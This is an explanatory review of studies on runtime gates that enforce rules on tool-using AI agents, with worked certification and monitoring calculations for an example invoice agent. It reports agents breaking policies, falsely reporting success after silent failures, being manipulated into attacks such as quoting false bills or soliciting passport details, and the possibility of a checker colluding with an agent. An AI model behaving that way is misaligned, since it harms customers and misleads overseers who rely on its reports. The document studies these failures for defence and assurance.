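*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. In 61% of them, the agent received no safety rules, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks clearly stated rules that somebody could check against a record of the agent's actions.

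The researchers then went through the rules for three benchmarks sentence by sentence. One of these, MedAgentBench, tests assistants that work with electronic medical records. It came without safety rules, so language models wrote 88 for it. After removing sentences that were not rules for the agent, Hong and colleagues judged how many of the rest a fixed program could enforce:

| Benchmark | Rules | A program can enforce |
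|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench, in-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of these 93 rules, 88 need only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five require the program to track the order of actions or the flow of information. The rules that a program could not enforce concern the agent's tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation, and common sense, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. A company can sometimes substitute a cruder rule, such as a gate that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but this gate would turn away customers who instead ask for their money back.

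The 74% figure covers the rules in three benchmarks, with every rule weighted equally. A company could encode three-quarters of its rules and still leave out the one whose breach would do the most harm.

### What a violation rate of zero means

Hong and colleagues ran agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 on these benchmarks, always with the full rules in the instructions. Without a gate, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that a program could have enforced, with the highest rate on medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. With the gate, no run broke any of these rules.

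The researchers set that zero by construction rather than measuring it, because a gate that blocks every call its rules forbid leaves no forbidden calls to count. To count violations without the gate, they ran the same checks in a mode that recorded forbidden calls but let them through. The same code therefore defined, counted and prevented the violations. If a programmer had mistakenly coded the invoice agent's daily cap as a limit on single payments, this kind of test would miss two smaller payments that together broke the cap, with or without the gate.

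The zero violation rate with the gate is only as reliable as the gate's code and the assumption that every action passes through it. The measured part of the experiment is the violation rate without the gate, which shows that putting rules in the instructions was not enough to prevent violations. That rate depends partly on the method, because the researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply information that some checks needed, such as the customer's ID.

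CAR-bench's own measure of rule-following, which relies partly on a model grader, rose from 83% to 97% with the gate. The remaining 3% could be breaches of rules the gate doesn't check or mistakes by the grader.

For the medical tasks, Hong and colleagues had coded only 23 of the 88 rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to translate more of the list into Cedar, a language for writing access rules. When they applied the new rules to logs of the gated runs, they found that the rules would have blocked a call in 167 of 300 ordinary runs (56%). The same runs had a violation rate of 0% under those 23 rules. The 56% isn't a reliable violation rate either, because the translated rules also had faults.

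### When blocking a call helps the agent succeed

A gate can make an agent more successful by stopping mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the airline tasks, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, even when the fare rules forbid it. The agent receives no error message and may report success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of a gpt-4o-mini agent's failures were silent in this way. They added four gates that check the database before the agent changes a booking and give a reason when they block the change.

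In five runs of each of 50 tasks, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 4 to 21 percentage points. A repetition with 15 new runs per task found almost the same rise, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, and its estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval for that gain starts at 0.4 points and nobody repeated the test.

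Most of the smaller model's gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one of these tasks, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs because the gate checked the booking record, while agents without gates did so in at most one run out of 16.

The retail tasks gave a different result because the retailer's tools already reject many forbidden changes. On eight of these tasks, Reddy and colleagues saw successes fall from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs, largely because of a bug that blocked corrected attempts. Sankar and colleagues found a similar pattern with their gate, LEANGUARD. When it explained its refusals, the success rate fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail but rose by about 2.5 percentage points in the airline and telecoms tasks. For the invoice agent, a gate on the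 payment cap is most likely to help if the bank accepts any well-formed payment. If the bank already enforces the cap, the gate adds little and may introduce errors.

Success in the airline tasks is also an unusual measure of usefulness, because *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that 24 of the 50 tasks require the agent to refuse. An agent that never changed a booking could therefore score as high as 48%, more than gpt-4o-mini achieved with its gates. A higher score may mean that the agent refuses more reliably, without completing more legitimate requests.

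Part of the gain may come simply from giving the agent a second chance. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this by sending back every proposed database change once. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50% of tasks with or without this step, compared with 72% when a gate sent back only suspicious changes. But with gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did.

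Agents also don't always recover from a refusal. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five runs. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with an explanation that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5% of the blocked actions after a bare refusal, compared with 9.1% after an explanation. Overall success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Only the drop with bare refusals was statistically significant.

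### The calls that LEANGUARD stopped

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on 278 τ²-bench tasks, running each task once per model and condition. In the two conditions with a gate, LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls. Some calls broke several kinds of rule:

| Problem | Example | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
| Invalid call | Using a tool that belongs to the customer's own phone | 551 |
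| Wrong order of steps | Acting before identifying the customer | 411 |
| Prohibited action | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |
| Wrong state | Cancelling a flight that has already departed | 157 |

Another 72 calls stopped because of faults in the connecting software.

These counts overstate the harm that the gate prevented. Without it, only 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs, changed the database. Most of the others failed or changed nothing. The 33 is a minimum, however, because the researchers couldn't tell from the logs of those runs whether the customer had confirmed an action. The gate stopped 338 calls because the customer hadn't confirmed them. On the other hand, 164 of the stopped calls broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's.

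A second benchmark, DTap, tests whether attackers can manipulate agents in fields such as finance, travel and medicine. In this test, LEANGUARD let agents read a customer's records and public data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecoms tasks, which rarely need changes, completion stayed at 75% while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Agents completed none of the ordinary travel, finance or legal tasks. The same restrictions would prevent an invoice agent from overpaying by blocking all its payments.

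LEANGUARD also stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Nearly half were general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Another 1,143 were financial trades, mostly orders to buy or sell at the market price, whose cost the gate couldn't determine in advance.

This caution stopped few ordinary tasks in the experiment. Agents completed 1,918 such tasks without the gate but not with it, and an unknown effect was the first obstacle in 67 of them. In 992 medical tasks, the gate had blocked the patient's registration, and in 810 others the agent lacked permission or approval for a change. If a company granted the missing permissions, unknown effects might become a more common obstacle.

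The gate could not stop harm in the agent's replies. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the gate had allowed no call that changed anything. In some of these attacks, the agent gave a false bill amount or asked for passport details under a pretext. The invoice agent could do the same in an email that follows every rule about recipients and payments.

### Friction and mistranslated rules

The rules that Mondl and colleagues generated would have blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs with Hong and colleagues' gate in which the agent tried to add something to a patient's record. The most common reasons were that the agent had not restated the patient's identity or obtained confirmation in the form the rules required.

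A live agent could have read the refusal, asked for confirmation and continued, but replaying old logs can't show whether it would have. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written instructions their rules covered, but didn't measure whether agents could still do their jobs. They warn that developers may switch off a gate that interferes with work too often.

The notes in their rule files show how translating instructions into rules can change the meaning. An earlier version of one rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for one, contrary to the instructions. Another rule forbids duplicate entries, although the instructions tell the agent to check whether a second entry is intended. A third treats allergies as checked if an earlier user message matches a pattern of words. Several sections of the instructions, including those on clinical reasoning, have no rules because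 no fixed program could check them.

Rules written by hand can be wrong too. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Basic-economy tickets | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

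Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any of the others raised it slightly. The baggage gate gave the same answer every time, but the answer was usually wrong. These gates also let an action through if the checking program crashed. That avoids extra friction, but a gate meant to guarantee compliance has to block the action if the check crashes.

Testing the rules on old logs can reveal such errors before they affect anyone. In *Think Before You Act*, a language model wrote the checks and then reviewed a sample of the calls they had flagged. After one round of repairs, the checks wrongly flagged 1.4% of correct calls, down from 11.3%, on airline tasks the model had not used for the repairs.

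### Gates that rely on a model

The gate in *Think Before You Act* combines fixed code with a model that answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a cancellation. In a single run of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the code alone raised success from 50% to 68%, the model alone to 57%, and the two together to 72%. This gate guarantees less than a purely deterministic one. Once the agent has used up its permitted revisions, its next proposal goes through unchecked.

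With the gate, the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose for four agents and fell for two. In the telecoms tasks, where the gate also stopped agents from giving up too early, the share rose for all eight agents. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent without the gate, went from 74.6% to 82.5%.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested checks that rely entirely on a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined each proposed call for wrong arguments, skipped steps and needless work. With an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, these checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and wrongly blocked only two of 429 successful scenarios. They caused far less disruption than Mondl and colleagues' rules would have, but four-fifths of the failures remained. The same Sonnet model also generated the scenarios and graded the results, so the checks may have worked partly because the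 checker and grader applied similar standards. And because agents vary between runs, some of the 30 failures might have succeeded on a second attempt without checks.

In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a model trained specifically to enforce written rules still let about 8% of attacks succeed.

### How far the results can be trusted

The experiments measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable:

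| Study | Test and agent model | Tasks and runs | Violations without and with the gate | Task success without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 50 tasks, first attempt | 52%, 0% by construction | 36%, 48% |
| Hong and colleagues | τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 50 tasks, first attempt | 20%, 0% by construction | 68%, 70% |
| Hong and colleagues | CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 tasks, first attempt | 21%, 0% by construction | 59%, 72% |
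| Hong and colleagues | MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 tasks, first attempt | 23%, 0% by construction | 59%, 67% |
| Reddy and colleagues | τ²-bench airline, gpt-4o-mini | 50 tasks, 5 runs each | No overall rate | 29.6%, 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | τ²-bench airline, GPT-5.2 | 50 tasks, 5 runs each | No overall rate | 61.2%, 71.6% |
| Sankar and colleagues | τ²-bench, five Qwen models | 278 tasks, 1 run per model | At least 2%, 0% by construction | 72.7%, 70.9% |
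| Sankar and colleagues | DTap, five Qwen models | 2,611 cases | Direct attacks: 57.9%, 5.9% | 53.1%, 12.5% |
| *Think Before You Act* | τ²-bench airline, six models | 50 tasks, 3 runs each | No overall rate | Solved every time: up for four models, down for two |
| Mondl and colleagues | MedAgentBench, logs of gated GPT-5 runs | 300 logs | 56% of runs blocked | Not measured |
| Naik and colleagues | Guardian Agent Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 scenarios | No overall rate | 30 failures rescued, 2 successes lost |

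Many of the differences in success are based on few runs. GPT-5's improvement from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks amounts to one task, and even GPT-4o's larger gain was not statistically significant, though the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were. With one run per task, ordinary variation can also look like an effect of the gate. The largest Qwen model solved 75.9% of tasks when LEANGUARD refused actions without explanation and 71.2% when it explained its refusals. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only without explanations, the agent in the other condition never received a refusal, so explanations could not have caused those failures.

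The simulated customers also affect the results. When *Think Before You Act* used a different model to play the customer, the gain in the telecoms tasks disappeared. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a model also stood in for the screen on which customers confirm a change, and it sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly. In one case it left out the customer's spending limit, and the gate correctly applied its rule to the false record.

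Researchers often tested their rules on the same benchmark they had written them for. When Reddy and colleagues repeated their test, they used new runs of the same 50 tasks, so the repeat doesn't show how the gates would handle unfamiliar requests. The choice of tasks also matters, since the gain was 30 points instead of 12 on a subset of eight tasks chosen because they had many violations. The invoice company could avoid both problems by writing its rules with last month's invoices and testing them, unchanged, on a random sample of this month's.

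Few of the experiments looked for violations outside the encoded rules. Sankar and colleagues had a model review the complete τ²-bench runs, and it flagged violations in 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% of runs with the gate and explanations. An audit of the 88 flagged runs in the second group found several causes. In some, the reviewing model had missed facts that the gate had checked. In others, the agent had broken a rule that the gate did not cover, for example by passing a customer to a human too early.

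An action can also be wrong without breaking any written rule. *Think Before You Act* examined 260 proposed changes to airline bookings and found that 101 were incorrect. Of those, 42 broke none of the rules the gate checked, because the rules described what the airline permits, not what the customer wanted. Similarly, the invoice agent could pay the wrong one of a supplier's two open invoices while staying below the cap and sending a prompt confirmation.

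## Combining the evidence and keeping it current

To approve the invoice agent, the company has to combine proofs, test results and comparisons between suppliers into one decision. It can set a requirement for each of the four rules and give approval only if the agent meets all four. The approval needs an expiry date, because the evidence applies only to the model, prompt, tools and invoices that the company tested.

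### What each rule needs

For the payment cap, the company needs the proof about the gate and a check that the proof's four conditions hold, including that every payment passes through the gate.

The approval should also specify whose payments the cap covers. With a cap of €10,000 per supplier, the agent could still pay €3 million to 300 suppliers in a day, perhaps after a software fault marks every invoice as urgent. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a controlled study in which gates checked one action at a time. Every gate worked correctly, but fleets of agents still exceeded their owner's risk limit by up to 48 times that limit. Mohammadi proposes a shared budget from which a trusted program deducts each action's possible loss, but considers estimating those losses an unsolved problem.

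The personal-data rule relies on a classifier, so the company has to measure how often forbidden emails get out while the gate is running. The company can have an ordinary program send the confirmations and test that program like any automated control. The hourly comparison of payments with sent emails covers every case, so the company doesn't need a sample.

Checking for equal treatment requires comparing many cases. Suppose 1,000 of the month's invoices come from foreign suppliers and 9,000 from domestic ones, and the agent pays about 10% of all invoices late. With one month's data, the company then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three percentage points between the two groups' late-payment rates.

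### Adding up the residual risk

The residual risk is the probability of a violation that remains with the gate in place. A violation can happen because an action avoids the gate, because somebody wrote the gate's rule wrongly, or because the classifier misses forbidden content. If a, w and m are the probabilities of a violation by each of these routes, then

residual risk ≤ a + w + m

This holds even if the three events are related. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same addition for agents with several layers of safeguards. If three layers each work with a probability of 99.9%, all three work with a probability of at least 99.7%. Assuming the layers are independent would raise this only to 99.7003%.

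Addition is right when any one of the events is enough to cause a violation. But a forbidden email gets through the gate only if the agent writes it and the classifier misses it. Multiplying two separately measured rates would understate the risk if the agent tends to write the kind of email the classifier misses. The company can avoid this by grading the emails the gate lets through.

A vendor may use the term "residual risk" differently. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) defines it as the share of risky runs in which the violating action still gets through. If that share is 10%, and 1% of the company's tasks are risky, one task in 1,000 ends in a violation.

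Suppose the company runs the gated agent on 20,000 different invoices in a simulation. A program compares all outgoing traffic with the gate's log and finds no action that bypassed the gate. A grader reads the emails from a random 6,000 of these runs and finds no personal data. To check the grader, the company plants 50 violations, and the grader finds all of them.

Each of these three results has its own statistical uncertainty. To be 95% confident in the total, the company divides the 5% error allowance among them before the test:

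| Measurement | Result | Share of the 5% | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that avoid the gate | 0 in 20,000 runs | 1% | At most 0.0230% |
| Violations that the grader finds | 0 in 6,000 runs | 2% | At most 0.0652% |
| Share of violations that the grader catches | 50 of 50 | 2% | At least 92.5% |

After allowing for violations the grader misses, m is at most 0.0652% / 0.925 = 0.0705%. Adding the 0.0230% gives a measured total of at most 0.094%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. The company could still see about nine disclosures a month at that rate, so somebody has to accept this limit explicitly. If the company allowed each measurement the full 5% chance of error, the upper bound on the total would fall to 0.068%, but the chance that at least one bound was wrong could be as high as 15%.

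The calculation also assumes that planted violations are as hard to detect as real ones.

### The part that rests on argument

The total leaves out w, the risk from a wrongly written rule. Some of this risk shows up in the test if the grader judges emails by what the company meant rather than by the gate's code. But if the company gave the grader the same mistaken definition of personal data, no number of runs would reveal the mistake.

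Proofs about the rules, like those of Sistla and colleagues, reduce this risk but don't remove it, because somebody has to choose what to prove. *CAGE* (2026) certifies decisions to authorise an agent's actions. It reports an error that occurred because a learned gate matched the actual policy poorly, even though the certificate remained valid for the gate as built.

For the invoice agent, the argument about w would rest on a lawyer's review, proofs about the rules and trials with ordinary requests. A one in 20 chance that the rule omits a kind of personal data found in 1% of emails would add roughly 0.05 percentage points, half the company's limit, to the expected violation rate. The one in 20 probability is a judgement, so the company should report it separately from the 95% bound.

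The payment cap has no classifier, so the remaining risks are that a payment bypasses the gate or that the rule is wrong. The company can reduce the first risk by giving the bank's login details only to the gate. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides its limit on unauthorised actions into two parts. One part follows from a fixed rule and holds even if the model that checks the agent's work colludes with the agent. The other grows as that model's detection rate falls.

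### What ends a pass

A change can invalidate the evidence for one rule and leave the evidence for another intact. The cap's proof covers any series of proposals, so it survives a new model, while the measured rate for personal data does not:

| Change | Payment cap | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Keep the proof, test again for ways around the gate | Measure again |
| Tool | Check that the gate covers it | Measure again |
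| Rule | Review and prove again | Run and grade again |
| Operational profile | Keep the proof, check for new routes to the bank | Reweight the old results or sample the new tasks |

When the personal-data rule changes, regrading old runs is not enough if the gate changes too, because an agent may behave differently when the gate blocks different emails. Reweighting the old results to match a new task profile works only if the old test contained every kind of task in that profile.

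*Recursive Governance* (2026) would have a company suspend the affected agent as soon as a vendor releases a new model version, discard the old baseline and reinstate the agent only after it passes a new validation. It allows no exceptions for agents in the top two tiers. For the invoice agent, suspension would stop payments unless clerks could take over, so the company should test a new version before switching to it where the vendor allows this. The draft Annex 22 is more flexible, but PIC/S would require a manufacturer to justify any decision not to retest.

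*AI Assurance* (2026) describes changing the model and the prompt together as riskiest, and recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination. Otherwise, an improvement from one could hide harm from the other.

Vendors don't always announce changes to their models. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with an older model, GPT-4o, as the evaluator. In eight runs in May, its main measure averaged 1.18. In June, with the same protocol and dated model name, it was zero in all eight runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update. Because the model was the evaluator, the result also suggests that a company should recheck its grader regularly.

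*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. This is weaker evidence of an update, because a single failure could be ordinary variation.

To look for unannounced changes, the company can rerun a fixed set of invoices every week. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on such a set and on a fresh one, and measuring the share of cases in which the outcome changes:

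D = P(old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome)

If an agent pays an invoice 90% of the time and refers it to a clerk 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will differ in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The company should therefore first compare the old version with itself, to get a baseline for comparing it with the new one. Comparing outcomes also misses a change in an email's content if the outcome is still "email sent", so the company has to grade the text as well.

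### How much old evidence still counts

Bensalem and colleagues observe that after a model update, the structure of their safety argument carries over, but the probabilities have to come from new runs. The invoice company can likewise keep its test scenarios, planted violations and gate proof, but it cannot simply add the new version's runs to the old ones.

Suppose the old version of an agent had 6,000 clean runs and the new one has 300. Pooling them gives an upper bound of 0.048% on the violation rate. But if the update has raised the rate to 0.5%, the new version still has a 22% chance of 300 clean runs. Using only the new runs gives an upper bound of 1%.

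Pooling assumes that both versions have the same violation rate, and testing this assumption takes many trials. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 3,679 trials per version. If a company ran that many trials of the new version and found no violations, it could rule out a rate of 0.1% without using the old version's trials.

The company can still use old evidence to set an explicit prior belief. Salako and Zhao describe conservative Bayesian methods for a system that replaces an older one or moves to a new environment. Suppose the old runs and details of what the vendor changed make the company 90% confident that the new version's rate is at most 0.05%. The conservative formula then requires 1,494 clean runs of the new version for 95% confidence that its rate is at most 0.1%. If the company is only 80% confident at the start, the formula requires 3,114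 clean runs, more than the 2,995 required by an ordinary test that uses no old evidence.

The saving therefore depends almost entirely on the company's reasons for believing the new version is no worse. The company might be justified in being 90% confident after correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, although small changes of wording can alter an agent's behaviour. It would not be justified in being that confident about a new model just because the name is similar.

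### Monitoring the agent in use

Suppose the agent discloses personal data in 0.01% of tasks when the company approves it, and the rate later rises to 0.1%. The expected number of disclosures goes from one a month to ten. If staff review a random 5% of tasks, or 500 a month, and catch every disclosure in them, they will still find only about one every two months, while about 20 happen.

In the first month after the increase, the review has only a 39% chance of finding a disclosure, so finding none is weak evidence that the rate has not risen. A 95% chance requires reviewing 2,995 tasks, which is six months of work at this pace or about 30% of one month's tasks. Finding one disclosure in a month is a strong warning, since it is eight times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

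A targeted review can find more disclosures. Suppose staff review the 500 tasks with the most warning signs, such as a new recipient or a draft that the gate blocked, and these contain 60% of all disclosures. They would find about six a month at the higher rate. The company can't estimate the overall rate from these tasks alone, so it should reserve part of the review for a random sample of the other tasks.

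Contradictions in the agent's records are another useful sign. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31%. A language model annotated the runs. Because the study included only failed runs, it does not show how many false alarms a search for contradictions would raise in successful ones.

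The gate's log covers every proposed email. Suppose the classifier normally catches 90% of forbidden emails. If one gets through each month, the gate blocks about nine others. If the agent starts writing ten times as many forbidden emails, the gate will correctly block about 90 a month, and staff would notice the increase in the first month.

But the rate can also rise because the classifier gets worse. If the agent still writes ten forbidden emails a month and the classifier starts missing all of them, disclosures also rise from one to ten, while correct blocks fall from nine to zero. In the gate's log, the agent would then appear to have improved. A sudden fall in blocks should therefore lead to testing the classifier with planted violations, just as a sudden rise would lead to checking the agent.

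| Monthly evidence | At a 0.01% rate | At a 0.1% rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of 500 tasks | 0.05 disclosures found | 0.5 found | Slow |
| Targeted review of 500 tasks | 0.6 found | 6 found | No overall rate |
| Gate log | 9 correct blocks | 90, or none if the classifier fails | Does not show misses |

*AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes recording people's decisions on risky actions in a cryptographically protected log and tracking how often they override the agent. For the payment cap, the company can do better than any of these methods by comparing every payment in the bank's records with the gate's log each day. This also catches the duplicate payments that, as Wang and colleagues note, an agent can make when it is restored from a saved state after a crash.

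The company should decide in advance which findings end the pass. If two confirmed disclosures in a quarter's random review end it, an agent with a 0.01% disclosure rate has a 1% chance of losing its pass by bad luck. An agent with a 0.1% rate has only a 44% chance of losing it, so random review can't be the only safeguard.

### What the certificate should state

A certificate has to contain enough detail for somebody else to reconstruct the decision and recognise when it no longer applies. For the personal-data rule, the company could write:

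| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, prompt, tools, gate, classifier and grader |
| Rule | The definition of personal data, with permitted business contact details |
| Operational profile | A random sample of the last two months' invoices |
| Independent runs | 20,000 invoices, one run each, with emails graded in 6,000 |
| Grader accuracy | Found 50 of 50 planted violations, so catches at least 92.5% |
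| Bound | At most 0.094% per task with 95% confidence, against a limit of 0.1% |
| Gate conditions | Who checked access, protection, data sources and behaviour after errors |
| Argument | Who reviewed the rule's meaning, and any doubts that remain |
| Expiry | Three months, or earlier after a listed change or two disclosures in a quarter's random review |

Zhao gives a similar record for an invented example, a customer-support chatbot with an estimated serious-failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The chatbot does not pass because the 2.5% limit applies to the upper bound. Zhao warns that an agent's record must also cover its intermediate actions and side effects. Ray would add the target for wrongly blocked actions and whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it.

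A certificate of this kind could form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide templates that link each claim to an argument and its evidence, and apply them to a government system for evaluating tenders. The evidence can include formal methods, test results, comparisons, expert judgement and data from use. These categories cover everything in the invoice company's decision. They also propose updating the safety case after each round of design or testing.

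AIUC-1, a commercial certification for agents launched in 2025, combines an audit with technical tests. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm that offers it, an auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the tests run thousands of adversarial prompts against it. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the certification is valid for 12 months, with new tests at least every three months. The frequent retests suit agents. But adversarial prompts measure resistance to attack, so even thousands of clean results would not bound the violation rate on ordinary invoices.

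In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses which agent and tools the certificate covers, and that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The company behind AIUC-1 writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Its founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if they certified bad agents. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly test results.
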